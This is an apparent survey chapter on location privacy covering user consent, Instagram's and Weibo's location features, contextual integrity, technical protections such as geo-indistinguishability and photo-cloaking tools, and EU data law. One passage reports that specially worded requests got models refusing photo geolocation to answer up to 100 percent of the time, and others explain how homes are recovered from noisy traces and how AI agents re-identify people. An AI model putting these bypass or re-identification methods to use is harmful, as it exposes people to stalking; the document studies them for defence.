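Investigative journalists have the strongest case for using individual traces. GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, notes that journalists can obtain the same commercial data, sometimes as free samples, to expose abusive surveillance. The Databroker Files depended on individual traces, since a table of totals would not have convinced a senior official that strangers could find their house. In 2024, WIRED followed nearly 200 phones from Jeffrey Epstein's private island back to neighborhoods and workplaces across the United States, using data that a broker had left exposed. Such traces cannot show whether a phone belonged to a guest, an employee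 or a victim, so the reporters had to decide whom to expose, as The Pillar did with the priest.

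## What users consent to and what they understand

Companies that collect or sell location data usually defend the practice by saying users agreed to it. Penlink, for example, says its suppliers obtain consent. But a tap on "Allow" is weak evidence of agreement unless the person knows what they are agreeing to, is free to refuse, knows what the data is for, and can change their mind later.

### Location sharing and the four conditions

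People often don't know even basic facts, such as which apps can read their phone's location. For *I'm Not for Sale*, Boutet and Morel (2025) asked 99 engineering students aged 20 to 26 to guess how many of their apps had location access and then check. Fifty-two guessed too low, 7 too high and 38 correctly, but 17 of those 38 chose the highest option, which had no upper limit, so some of them may also have guessed too low. On average, 11 apps had access while in use and almost 3 had it all the time. Ten percent of the students doubted that location data could identify anyone, although all of them had taken data science courses.

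Users' ability to refuse to share their location varies by service. A user can deny a weather app access to their location and type in a city instead, with little inconvenience. Users of Chinese social media had no such option in April 2022, when the platforms began displaying each user's province, or their country if they were abroad, based on their internet address. Zhang (2024), in *Place-based privacy*, studied the reaction on Weibo, a microblogging site. Some users objected that their location was shown regardless of their phone's location settings, and that verified accounts could hide their location while ordinary users could not.

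An app's stated purpose for collecting location may be true but incomplete. Mara's weather app may say that it needs her location for the forecast, while advertising code inside the app receives the same position. According to InternetUA's *Instagram Map розкриває геолокацію* (2026), Instagram says that it keeps data from its map of friends' locations for three days and does not use it to target ads. But the North Carolina Department of Justice warns that Instagram may still collect location for advertising after a user turns map sharing off. Both statements can be true because Instagram also collects location in ways that its promise about the map does not cover.

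To withdraw consent, people have to remember what they allowed. About 74 percent of the students in Boutet and Morel's study had at least one app that they did not actively use but that could still read their location. Newer versions of Android automatically revoke permissions from unused apps, but neither the user nor Android can withdraw location data that an app has already passed on.

### How users received Instagram's map

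Meta added a location-sharing map to Instagram in the United States in August 2025. According to Meta's *New Instagram Features to Help You Connect* (2025), location sharing is off unless the user opts in. Users can share with all mutual followers, a smaller group or nobody. Once sharing is on, their location updates whenever they open the app or return to it. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that the app also asked users to confirm their choice.

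The reaction was still hostile. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says 'people are confused' about how the Instagram map works* reported more than 850,000 posts about it on Meta's Threads network by the day after the launch. Several prominent accounts wrongly said that sharing was on by default.

The mistake was understandable because the map also showed posts and stories from the past 24 hours that carried a location tag, whatever the user's sharing setting. Engadget's reporter had set sharing to "no one" but still appeared at San Francisco's botanical gardens after tagging a story there. Followers had always been able to see such tags, but only by opening each post. Mosseri said people saw themselves on the map and assumed that others could see them too.

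A week later, the Attorneys General of 37 states (2025) asked Instagram to bar minors from sharing their location, alert adults to the risks and the planned uses of the data, and make the feature easy to switch off. *Safety, Privacy, and Instagram's Location Sharing Features* (2025), written for survivors of domestic violence and stalking, notes that the map is off by default but that the app may ask users to turn it on.

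Meta's *Now In India, Instagram rolls out Map feature to help people connect* (2025) reports that by October the map permanently showed users whether they were sharing their location, tagged posts no longer carried a profile photo, and users saw a preview of how a tagged post would look on the map. Meta gave no figures on whether these changes reduced the confusion. In June 2026, InternetUA was still telling Ukrainian readers that all their mutual followers could see their exact position unless they checked their settings carefully, which contradicts the default Meta had announced. The article also described wartime risks, such as revealing the routes of soldiers and volunteers.

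### What an agreement to share does not cover

Someone who shares a post or a position agrees to disclose that item, but not what a model can infer from it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can foresee such inferences. They showed 240 American adults short texts, each of which let a language model infer one of eight attributes, such as location, age or income. Participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying which attribute a text revealed. Nearly half were concerned when they learned the answer. The texts were synthetic, so people might judge their own writing better.

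Users can also be surprised by how much their photos reveal about location. *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (Ma, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2025) tested an app that shows users what a language model and a text reader find in their photos. Nineteen people who posted regularly used it for two weeks and checked 682 photos, of which the app flagged 54.7 percent. About half of the flagged photos contained only text, which does not always reveal a place, but roughly a quarter of all the photos showed a landmark or venue that the model could identify. The app's abilities surprised 14 of the 19 participants. One had assumed that all mountains looked alike until the app named the place where she had photographed one.

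People can know that AI models can find locations without knowing which of their own posts are revealing. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 Chinese users about AI models that analyze social media videos. Fourteen mentioned that models can infer location, and eight feared that strangers could identify them or publish their personal details. One was shocked when a model named their street from a photo of a pigeon. Another suspected that a model had read the location data in their photo album. Someone who believes this could remove the data from a photo but leave the revealing background in place.

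Posts also become more revealing as models improve. The Reddit comments in Staab and colleagues' test were written before such language models existed. Suppose someone has 500 old photos online, and the best tool at the time could locate 5 percent of them to within 1 km. If a newer tool can locate 25 percent that precisely, the number of exposed photos rises from 25 to 125, even if the person posts nothing new.

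Companies can also find new uses for old posts. In July 2026, Meta's image generator Muse Image let anyone create pictures of a person from that person's public Instagram account without notifying them, according to The News International's *Your public Instagram photos are now AI fodder by default* (2026). Meta soon removed the feature from Instagram after an uproar, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Meta pulls the plug on Muse Image following Instagram uproar*. The dispute was about faces, not locations, but the problem was the same because users had made their photos public before this use existed.

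Other people can expose someone who has agreed to nothing. Suppose Mara never tags her location, but each of the five friends she dines with tags the restaurant 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

After ten such dinners, the probability that somebody has revealed at least one is over 99 percent. Friends can also reveal a user's location without tags, since Luceri and colleagues' model located users partly from their friends' positions. Wiedemann and colleagues' attacker learned to recognize types of places from other people's labeled visits, so people who label their check-ins help others profile those who don't. Deleting an account may not help, because contacts can still share information about a person. Ma and colleagues cite research on "shadow profiles", which consist of such information.

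Finally, people can't take back every copy of the location data they share. If Mara deletes her check-in at the climbing gym, anyone who saved it still has it, and companies she has never heard of may still hold a position that went through an ad auction. Twitter's hidden coordinates were still available years after its apps stopped attaching them. A model trained on a person's data can also retain traces of it after the company deletes the original. People may not realize this. Wang, Taft and colleagues cite a study by Malki and colleagues in which many chatbot users misunderstood what deleting their data or opting out of training would do.

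### Do people reveal their preferences by sharing?

People may knowingly trade their location for something they value. More than 450 million people use Snapchat's map of friends' locations each month, according to Snap's *How Location Sharing Is Redefining How Friends Connect*. The company also reports that friends who share their locations exchange more messages, although close friends may be more likely to do both. *Perché ci piace così tanto condividere la nostra posizione in tempo reale?* (Onofreiasa, 2026) says that people often associate sharing their live location with trust and safety. Some of Ma and colleagues' participants liked to tag trips and restaurants as a personal diary, and one said she was "totally aware" of what she posted.

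On this view, what people do is better evidence of their preferences than what they tell a researcher, because turning off location means giving something up and expressing worry in a survey does not. Learning more about data collection does not always put people off. Boutet and Morel cite a study of Google's activity dashboard, which shows users the data that the company holds about them. Participants were surprised by the amount of data, but most became less concerned and saw more benefit in its collection.

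The privacy paradox is the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their actual behavior. Grainge and colleagues describe this gap as persistent and especially dangerous for location data. In Zhang's survey of 491 Chinese internet users, respondents worried about how platforms collect and use their locations, yet most kept location services on and allowed access when an app requested it.

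But in the same survey, more worried respondents generally took more precautions, though the correlations were weak to moderate (0.15 to 0.47). Nearly 60 percent said they had stopped using particular social media platforms since the compulsory location display began. These answers are self-reported, and over 90 percent of the respondents had a university degree, so the figures may not hold for the wider public.

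Unused apps are a better test of the trading argument, because someone who never opens an app gets nothing in return for their location. Boutet and Morel recorded 51 reasons for leaving location access on for unused apps. In 15 cases, the student wanted to leave it on in case they needed the app. In 30 cases, the student had forgotten, had not thought about it, or did not know that the app collected location. In the other 6, the student said they were lazy. At most 15 of the 51 reasons look like deliberate trades.

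People's intentions also change when they learn more about what they are consenting to. After the students explored a tool that inferred home, workplace, gender and personality from sample traces, 57 percent were surprised and 47 percent planned to reduce apps' access. Boutet and Morel suggest that Google's dashboard had the opposite effect because it showed the data without the risks. Their own result is limited because they measured intentions and the traces were not the students' own.

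People also care about the purpose of tracking. Participants in experiments cited by Kessler and McKenzie wanted more money when the tracking was commercial, but a permission prompt doesn't let users express that preference. Turning on a friends' map is good evidence that someone wants their friends to see their location, but little evidence of whether they would accept its sale to a broker.

### What better notices can and cannot do

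A second response is that consent would work if companies properly explained what users are agreeing to. Most notices describe the data a company collects. A better notice would show users, before they post a photo, what a model can infer from it. Ma and colleagues' app did roughly this, and 10 of its 19 users planned to change how they take or share photos. One now moves the camera away from street names and bus stops. Three felt freer to post because the app had checked their pictures, so good notices can support sharing as well as caution. Boutet and Morel also cite a 2015 field study in which most people restricted some app permissions after learning what the apps collected.

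Warnings can lose their effect when repeated. One of Ma and colleagues' participants said they become "numbing" after a while. General knowledge may also have little effect. In Zhang's survey, people who knew more about how location tracking works, or how to avoid it, were only slightly more concerned, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.14. Those who knew more about privacy law were less concerned, and Zhang suggests this may be because they trust the law more.

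The strongest evidence against relying on notices comes from the second half of Wang, Taft and colleagues' experiment. The researchers told participants exactly which attribute a model could infer from each text and asked them to rewrite it to prevent that inference. Only 28 percent of the rewrites worked. Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy, while more general or ambiguous wording worked better. ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded more often than the participants' own, so software may help where a warning does not. Even a perfect notice reaches only the person posting, not a friend in the background of a photo, and it cannot list what future models will infer.

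### Limiting uses directly

A third position holds that rules should limit what companies may do with location data, rather than relying on users' consent. Restaurant hygiene rules already work this way, protecting customers without requiring them to inspect the kitchen. A ban on using location data to set insurance prices, for example, would protect Mara whether the data came from her phone, a friend's post or an old photo, and it would still apply as models improve.

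The main objection to limits on use is that lawmakers would have to decide which uses are harmful, and they might ban deals that some people want, such as car insurers' discounts for drivers who accept tracking. Limits are also hard to enforce when the use is secret. Mara, for example, would not know why an insurer had raised her price.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to decide which uses to limit. It describes any flow of information by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms under which it is shared (the "transmission principle"). Each social setting, such as medicine, friendship or work, has norms about these features. A flow that breaks the norms of its setting may violate privacy, even if the information was never secret. The table applies this to a running route that Mara shares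 with friends through a fitness app.

| Feature | Friends see the route | An insurer uses the route |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mara | Mara |
| Sender | Mara | The app's maker, or a broker that bought the data |
| Recipient | Friends who follow her | A health insurer |
| Type of information | Where, when and how fast she ran | An estimate of her health and habits |
| Terms | Friends may look and encourage her, but not sell it | A sale under terms that she accepted when she installed the app |

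Only the subject stays the same, so the insurer's use needs scrutiny under the theory. Some new flows are improvements, so Nissenbaum would next ask how this one affects people's interests, whether it respects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. The insurer could argue that active customers deserve lower prices. But Mara shares her runs for company and encouragement, and she might stop if a month off with a bad knee could raise her premium.

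If Mara sent her routes to the insurer herself in return for a discount, she would be the sender and the terms would be a bargain she understood. Contextual integrity therefore allows for consent as one of several possible terms for sharing data. The bargain could still harm others. If most active customers accepted it, the insurer could assume that those who refused were less active and charge them more.

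The theory is less helpful where norms are unsettled. On Instagram's map, the same followers could see the same tags as before, so the five features had hardly changed, yet many users felt exposed. A defender could reply that a map of all a person's recent tags is a different kind of information from a tag on one post.

Weibo's location display raises a harder problem, because users disagreed about what the norm should be. Zhang reports an April 2022 poll of 236,000 Weibo users in which about 46 percent supported the display, 35 percent opposed it and 19 percent did not care. Supporters thought it would discourage disinformation and said that honest people had nothing to hide. Opponents feared harassment and regional prejudice, and objected that nobody had asked them. The poll was not a random sample, and nationalist users were trying to dominate the discussion, so the true split may differ.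 Some people had no opinion about the display of other users' locations but formed one when they saw their own on the screen.

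## Technical protections and how well they work

Technical protections make it harder to infer private information from location data, either by changing the data before anyone else receives it or by changing the models that analyze it. Rules about how companies may use the data, by contrast, work only if someone enforces them. The table shows who has to apply each protection and whether it can help once the data is public or has been sold.

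| Protection | Who must apply it | Help with data already out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloaking: reporting an area that holds several people | A server that knows everyone's position | None |
| Geo-indistinguishability: adding random noise to a position | The user's phone or an app | None |
| Differentially private totals: publishing counts with noise | Whoever holds the records | None |
| Synthetic traces: publishing artificial movements | Whoever holds the records | None |
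| On-device storage and federated learning: keeping records on the phone | The app's developer or the phone's maker | None |
| Unlearning: removing one person's influence from a trained model | Whoever runs the model | Changes the model, but not copies of the data |
| Removing a photo's metadata (the hidden data stored with it) | The user or the platform | Cleans old uploads, but not saved copies |
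| Altering a photo's pixels or background | The user or the platform | Replaces old uploads, but not saved copies |
| Limiting how precisely a model answers | The model's developer | Covers old photos too, but only in that model |

### Sharing an area with k people

Cloaking replaces an exact position with an area that contains at least k people, so that an observer cannot tell which of them sent a request. *Anonymous Usage of Location-Based Services Through Spatial and Temporal Cloaking* (Gruteser and Grunwald, 2003) proposes algorithms that reduce the precision of places and times until at least k people could have sent the request. Using traffic counts and maps, it estimates a median resolution of 125 meters, which is precise enough for directions.

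The number k describes how well the sender's identity is hidden, but not how well their location is. Suppose k is 20 and Mara looks up a bus from a clinic's waiting room with 19 other people. The smallest area that holds 20 people is the clinic. An observer cannot tell which of the 20 sent the request, but anyone who knows that Mara is among them learns that she is at a clinic. In the countryside, the same k might produce an area several kilometers wide. Shokri, Troncoso and colleagues concluded in *Unraveling an Old Cloak* (2010) that areas built from users' positions do not reliably protect location privacy and may harm it.

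In *PrivacyGrid* (2008), Bamba, Liu and colleagues added location l-diversity, which also requires the area to contain several different places. Mara's area would then grow to include, say, a café and a gym. But the clinic would still be the best guess if most people who come to that block on a Tuesday morning are patients.

Repeated requests weaken cloaking further. If 20 people share Mara's area at 09:00 and 20 share her new area at 18:00, she may be the only person in both groups. The server that draws the areas also needs every user's location, which makes it an attractive target for hackers and police.

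### Adding noise to each position

Geo-indistinguishability needs no trusted server, because the phone changes its own position before sending it. Andrés and colleagues proposed it in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012). In a form equivalent to the one in *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020), a later version for road networks, the condition is

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here x and x′ are any two possible true positions, d is the distance between them, M is the random procedure that produces the reported position, and S is any set of positions it might report. When ε is small, a report is almost as likely from one place as from another nearby, so an observer can learn little from it about which is the true one.

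If ε is ln(4)/200 per meter, or about 0.0069, a report can be at most 4 times as likely from one place as from another 200 meters away. The limit is 1.4 times for places 50 meters apart and about 1,000 times for places a kilometer apart, so the guarantee hides which building a person is in but not which district. If an observer thought Mara was equally likely to be at a clinic or at a café 200 meters away, one report could raise the clinic's probability from 50 percent to at most 80 percent. One report can't change the odds between those two places by more than a factor of 4, whatever else the observer knows.

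The standard way to meet the condition is planar Laplace noise, which reports position z with probability density

f(z) = (ε² / 2π) · e^(−ε · d(x, z))

The phone picks a random direction and then a random distance. The mean distance is 2/ε, about 289 meters in this example. Half of the reports fall within 242 meters of the true position, and one in 20 lands more than 684 meters away. A search for nearby cafés still works if the phone requests results for a wider area and sorts them itself.

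The protection fails for places that a person returns to. Suppose Mara's phone sends one report from home every night for 60 nights, with fresh noise each time. The noise has a standard deviation of √3/ε, or about 250 meters, on each axis (north–south and east–west). Averaging the 60 reports reduces the error by a factor of √60, to about 32 meters on each axis. The average would typically fall about 38 meters from her true home, closer than the 61 meters that Krumm's best rule achieved with real GPS readings. An observer who calculated the most likely point instead of the average would do slightly better.

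The guarantee weakens as reports accumulate. For n reports from the same place, the limit becomes e^(n · ε · d). At 200 meters, the limit rises from a factor of 4 for one report to 16 for two, and after 60 it is too large to give meaningful protection. To keep the factor at 4 over all 60 nights, the phone would have to divide ε by 60, which would increase the mean displacement to about 17 km. Andrés and colleagues themselves showed that privacy falls as traces get longer.

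A phone could instead add random noise to her home location once and reuse the same false position every night. Averaging the reported positions would then not bring an attacker any closer to her home. But the false position would recur as regularly as the real one, so it could still help to single out her trace.

### Three protections tested on real traces

After reversing the anonymization of YJMob100K, Mishra and colleagues tested whether stronger methods would have protected its 100,000 users. They first added planar Laplace noise to every point, at a setting corresponding to a 1 km radius. Nagoya was still the best match among Japan's ten largest cities. Errors in locating people's homes grew only somewhat with the noise, as the averaging example would suggest. The researchers did not measure how much this noise reduced the data's usefulness.

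They next tried randomized response, which divides the city into m squares and makes each phone lie at random. The phone reports its true square with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1)

and otherwise reports one of the other squares, each with probability q = 1 / (e^ε + m − 1). An analyst who knows p and q can still estimate how many people are in a square:

estimated share = (reported share − q) / (p − q)

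The table works through an invented city with 1,000 squares and 100,000 people, about 100 to a square.

| | ε = 2 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a phone reports its true square | 0.7% | 28.8% |
| Times the home square appears in 400 reports from home | about 3 | about 115 |
| Typical error in the estimated number of people in a square | about 1,600 | about 30 |

At ε = 2, several wrong squares would appear about as often as the home's square, but the population estimates would be worthless. At ε = 6, the estimates would be usable, but anyone could pick out the home. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. When ε was 2 or below, homes and workplaces became much harder to recover, but the estimated population map diverged sharply from the true one. When ε was 6 or above, the map was accurate, but the recovery rate climbed back toward its original level.

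Finally, they shuffled the numbers of the squares separately for each user, so that neighboring squares no longer appeared next to each other. Inferred homes and workplaces were then far from the true ones, but the population map was nearly useless too. Its correlation with Nagoya's population fell to 0.40, though this was still more than 0.10 higher than for any other city. That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison uses only 25 blocks, and two unrelated rankings of 25 items would have a correlation of 0.40 or more about one time in 40.

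No setting in these tests gave both strong privacy and useful traces, but the researchers tested only the shuffle and methods that alter points one at a time. They left out PrivTrace, a 2023 method that generates artificial traces with a formal privacy guarantee for whole trajectories, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of map cells.

### Publishing totals

Counts are enough for many public uses of location data, but plain counts can still expose individuals. If one person lives in a remote house, the number of phones that traveled from there to a clinic records that person's visit. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Fengli Xu and colleagues, who rebuilt individual trajectories from the number of phone users at each cell tower over time, with 73 to 91 percent accuracy. The attack works because people move predictably, so the counts from one hour can be matched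 to those of the next.

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about one person. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Geo-indistinguishability has the same form as differential privacy but uses the distance between places instead of the difference between datasets. For a count, the usual method adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2 · Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count. If each person counts once and ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 people. That barely affects a flow of 2,000 but hides whether a flow of one or two exists.

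Δ is large for travel data unless the publisher limits it. A courier who makes 600 trips a month between two districts could change the count for that route by 600, and hiding that change would take noise of about 850. Publishers therefore cap how many trips each person contributes, which makes the totals slightly too low. The guarantee also weakens with every release, because the values of ε add up. Thirty daily tables at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 30 for someone who appears in all of them.

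Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics, is the strongest protection for data that others will reuse, and Google applied it to its pandemic mobility reports. It protects individuals but not groups. Strava's heatmap would have exposed military bases even with such noise, because many soldiers ran the same loops. The company that publishes the data also keeps the exact records, which can still be breached, sold or requested by police.

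### Artificial traces

Some researchers train a generative model on real traces and publish the synthetic traces it produces, which should show realistic movement but belong to no real person. Useful traces are hard to produce because a model can reproduce average speeds and trip lengths and still generate car trips that pass through a forest. In *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend testing realism separately from statistical similarity, and also testing how well other models perform when trained on the synthetic data.

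A review found that most papers on neural networks that generate location traces contain no privacy test. The papers assume that the traces are anonymous because the model starts from random noise and samples its output randomly. That assumption is unsafe because a model can reproduce a trace it has memorized, and models that predict the next place a person will visit memorize some of their training traces.

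Papers that report a privacy test usually check whether a classifier can link the artificial traces to the original users. Cherigui and colleagues argue that a failure to link them gives a false sense of privacy. They focus on what they call blurring models, which alter real traces one at a time, so each output corresponds to one real person. Such a model can leak information about the people it learned from and the people whose traces it alters. The researchers built a membership inference attack against blurring models that earlier work had judged private because a classifier could not link their outputs to the original users.

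The linking test checks whether a classifier can match an artificial trace to the real trace it came from, while the new attack checks whether a real trace was in the training data. If a hospital trained a generator on its patients' movements, a classifier might be unable to tell which artificial trace came from Mara's. An attacker could still work out that her trace was in the training data, and so that she was a patient.

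### Keeping the records on the phone

If location records never leave the phone, no company can sell or lose them. In December 2023, Google announced that it would move Timeline, its record of users' past places, from its servers to their phones. Many services could work this way. Mara's weather app, for example, could download the forecast for the whole region and pick out her town on her phone. On-device storage does not protect her from a partner who knows her passcode or stop other apps from sending out her location.

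Federated learning extends the idea to training. Each phone improves its own copy of a shared model with its own data and sends back only the changes, and a server averages them:

new model = old model + Σ (nᵢ / n) · Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change from phone i, nᵢ is the number of records on that phone, and n is the total number of records on all phones.

A phone's update to the model can reveal the data behind it, because it can record a rare trip just as a Markov chain's counts can. Developers can encrypt the updates so that the server sees only the sum from many phones, and can add noise for differential privacy. Without noise, the finished model may still memorize a rare trip, but adding noise can badly reduce accuracy, as it did in Cai and colleagues' test of a next-place model.

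### Making a trained model forget

Retraining a model from scratch without a deleted user's records is the surest way to remove their influence, but it takes a lot of computation. A less demanding method splits the training data into, say, 20 parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one. This method is poorly suited to location data because one person's movements often overlap with those of people in other parts, however the data is split.

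Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. *TraceHiding* (Faraji and Papagelis, 2025) does this for models that identify which user a trajectory belongs to. It trains a "student" model to imitate the existing one on the remaining data while unlearning the deleted user. The method scores each trajectory's importance using features such as its length and variety of places. It unlearns unusual trajectories more strongly and leaves common patterns, such as a main road that thousands of people use, largely intact.

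Faraji and Papagelis tested it on movement data from Rome and New York and on the GeoLife dataset, with five types of model. It ran up to 40 times faster than retraining, lost little accuracy, and resisted membership inference about as well as other unlearning methods. However, the method changes how the model responds to the deleted data without making its internal parameters match those of a retrained model, so it doesn't prove that the data's influence is gone. Unlearning also depends on a request, and Mara cannot ask a company to make its model unlearn her trace if she doesn't know that the company bought it.

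### Hiding where a photo was taken

Removing metadata deletes the coordinates stored in a photo's file. Major platforms and operating systems now often do this by default. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics object because some people want to share where a picture was taken. A platform that strips the coordinates after upload has still received them, so only removal on the phone keeps them from the company. Neither method removes visual clues to the location from the picture itself.

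Adversarial changes alter a photo's pixels slightly so that a model misreads the scene while people notice little. The person protecting the photo cannot inspect a commercial model's internals, so the software optimizes the change against a model it can inspect and relies on the effect carrying over to the commercial one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, optimized against GeoCLIP because it learned to match images to GPS coordinates. They changed an image generator's compressed representation of the photo rather than changing the pixels directly. Three expert raters gave the results more than 4.85 out of 5 for looking natural and like the original.

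Other systems edit the location clues in a picture. GeoCloak, by Wu and colleagues, is based on the observation that a small sign at the edge of a picture often reveals where it was taken. One AI agent lists the clues and guesses the location. A second agent erases, replaces or restyles the clues, or adds a decoy, and it can also apply adversarial changes. The process repeats until the first agent can no longer name the right country, or for at most 20 rounds. A check after every round rejects edits that alter the main subject or make the picture look too different from the original.

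Shi and colleagues built GeoShift, which picks a false location with a similar climate and landscape and edits the photo to match. In one example, it made a photo of a ship in San Diego look like it was taken in Sydney by changing the ship's name, two other pieces of text and the flag, and by adding a faint watermark with a Sydney location and date. The table shows how the three systems performed against commercial models.

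| Protection | Attacking model | Photo counts as located if | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial changes (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | within 1 km | 19.1% | 2.3% |
| | GPT-5 | within 25 km | 59.3% | 33.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | within 1 km | 18.2% | 3.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | within 25 km | 61.1% | 46.4% |
| GeoShift (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini-3-Flash | within 1 km | 25.7% | 3.8% |
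| | Gemini-3-Flash | within 25 km | 58.5% | 12.0% |
| GeoCloak (Wu and colleagues) | Gemini-3.1-Pro | in the right city | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| | GPT-5.4 | in the right city | 39.5% | 12.2% |

The studies used different photos, so rows for different systems can't be compared directly. Within each study, all three protections sharply reduced precise answers, but models still placed many of the adversarially changed photos in the right city. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adversarial changes raised the median error only from 18 to 26 km. In the paper's main results, predictions shifted by more than 2,500 km, the figure given in its introduction, for only one of the ten combinations of model and photo set.

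Editing the location clues in a photo seems to protect it more than adding adversarial noise. On one set of photos, GeoCloak, which does both, cut average city-level accuracy across 11 attack setups from 24.1 to 4.0 percent. Accuracy was 5.1 percent with the clue edits alone and 15.4 percent with the noise alone. In tests by Shi and colleagues, erasing clues worked less well than building a consistent false location.

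An attacker who suspects that a photo has been edited can locate it somewhat more accurately. When Wu and colleagues told models to disregard clues that might be planted, accuracy on protected photos rose from 11.1 to 15.9 percent, while accuracy on unedited photos fell slightly. Against GeoShift, an attacker using Gemini-3-Flash located 9.0 percent of photos within 1 km when allowed three guesses, up from 3.8 percent with one. In about two thirds of GeoShift's failures, the attacking model detected contradictions among the clues and rejected the planted ones. In the rest, the photo contained a feature as distinctive as a landmark.

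Even at a low success rate, a large collection will still have some photos that can be located. If 3.8 percent of 500 protected photos can be placed within 1 km, that is about 19 photos, compared with about 130 without protection, and any that cluster around one place would still stand out. If the software moves each photo to a different false city, the contradictions could expose the edits, so Shi and colleagues suggest moving all photos from one place to the same false location.

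These tools also have drawbacks for honest users. GeoCloak takes a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photo. It needs the photo's true location, which it sends to the companies whose models it uses unless the user runs it on open models. A photo with a false flag, sign and date also misleads everyone who sees it, including friends, journalists and courts. Cropping the sign out of a picture of someone's street would be more honest, even if it protects less.

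An edit made today also has to work against later models. Every attacking model in the table is older than the ones Jiang and colleagues tested in November 2026. Once a stranger has saved a copy, nobody can improve its protection.

### Models that choose how precisely to answer

Developers can protect photos that are already public by restricting their models' answers about them. The simplest restriction is refusal, but Wang and colleagues found that specially worded requests raised response rates to as high as 100 percent. Refusing every request would also block harmless uses, such as a tourist asking for the name of a cathedral.

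Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, tried to make a model's location answers only as precise as is appropriate for each image. They used 1,198 images that people had sorted into three levels: give no location or at most the continent (for images such as a private home), give the country or city, or give the exact place (for images such as a famous landmark).

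The researchers found that a model's internal activations, recorded just before it answers, indicate the appropriate level better than the answer itself does. Their method uses this in two steps. It calculates a score

u = (h − h̄) · a

where h is the list of activations for this photo and question, h̄ is the average over many examples, and a is the direction along which the three levels line up. Two cutoffs turn the score into a level. While the model writes its answer, the method then adds a fixed vector to its activations, which pushes the answer toward less detail for the first level and more detail for the last. It leaves answers at the middle level alone.

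In tests on four small open models, the share of answers at the right level of detail rose from 33–47 percent to 54–59 percent. The starting point was low, since a model that always withheld the location would have been right for 40 percent of the test images. After the change, 17–31 percent of answers still gave too much detail. Even when the researchers supplied the correct level, only 65–74 percent of answers matched it, so choosing the right level is only part of the problem. Conventional retraining did better on two of the four models.

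The approach depends on the developer choosing to apply it. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the added vector, and a stalker can switch to another company's model. The protection is also based only on the photo, so a homeowner and a stalker who upload the same picture of a house get the same treatment.

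## What the law protects

Most technical protections work only if a company chooses to apply them. Laws can require companies to do so, but how far they do depends on where a person lives and who holds the data. The European Union has one general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any organization that handles personal data. The United States has no federal equivalent, so Americans rely on consumer protection law, telecommunications law, state statutes and the Constitution's limits on police searches.

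### Is a trace personal data?

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Its definition lists location data among the things that can identify someone. Under Recital 26 in the preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means of identification that the data's holder or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available. If nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

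The EU Court of Justice applied this test to online advertising in March 2024. IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, had set the rules for how websites record a visitor's tracking choices as a short string of characters. The court ruled that the string is personal data if someone can, by reasonable means, link it to an identifier such as an IP address. IAB Europe could not make the link alone, but its members had to give it the necessary information on request. An advertising ID with a list of positions attached reveals far more than a string of consent choices, so brokers can hardly argue that their records are not personal data.

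A September 2025 ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, gave companies more freedom to handle pseudonymous data. After a Spanish bank failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. The court held that whether pseudonymous data counts as personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. The Board could identify the commenters, so it still had to tell them that Deloitte would receive their comments.

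Several weeks of pseudonymous positions are hard to call anonymous, at least in countries with good public directories. If a broker replaces the advertising IDs in its traces with new codes and sends the traces to a university, the university could cite the SRB ruling and argue that it has no key. But Deloitte would have needed the Board's database to identify anyone, whereas a trace itself contains clues, above all a home and a workplace. The agents that Thees and colleagues tested often used these to find a name within minutes and at low cost, and Recital 26 lists both time and cost as factors. The agents did not always succeed, but a recipient cannot tell in advance which traces can be linked to a name.

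The Court of Justice said in a 2016 case about IP addresses that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it. Taken literally, a ban on re-identification could help take location traces outside the GDPR. That would be odd, because a ban does little to stop a stalker or a foreign buyer.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would depart from a 2023 ruling on vehicle identification numbers, in which the court treated data as indirectly personal for a company that passes it to others who can identify the owner. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the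 change, which needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

The proposal would benefit a broker that never looks up names but sells to customers who do. Low-cost re-identification agents weaken even that broker's defense, because a broker able to run them has the means to identify people itself.

### Are inferences covered?

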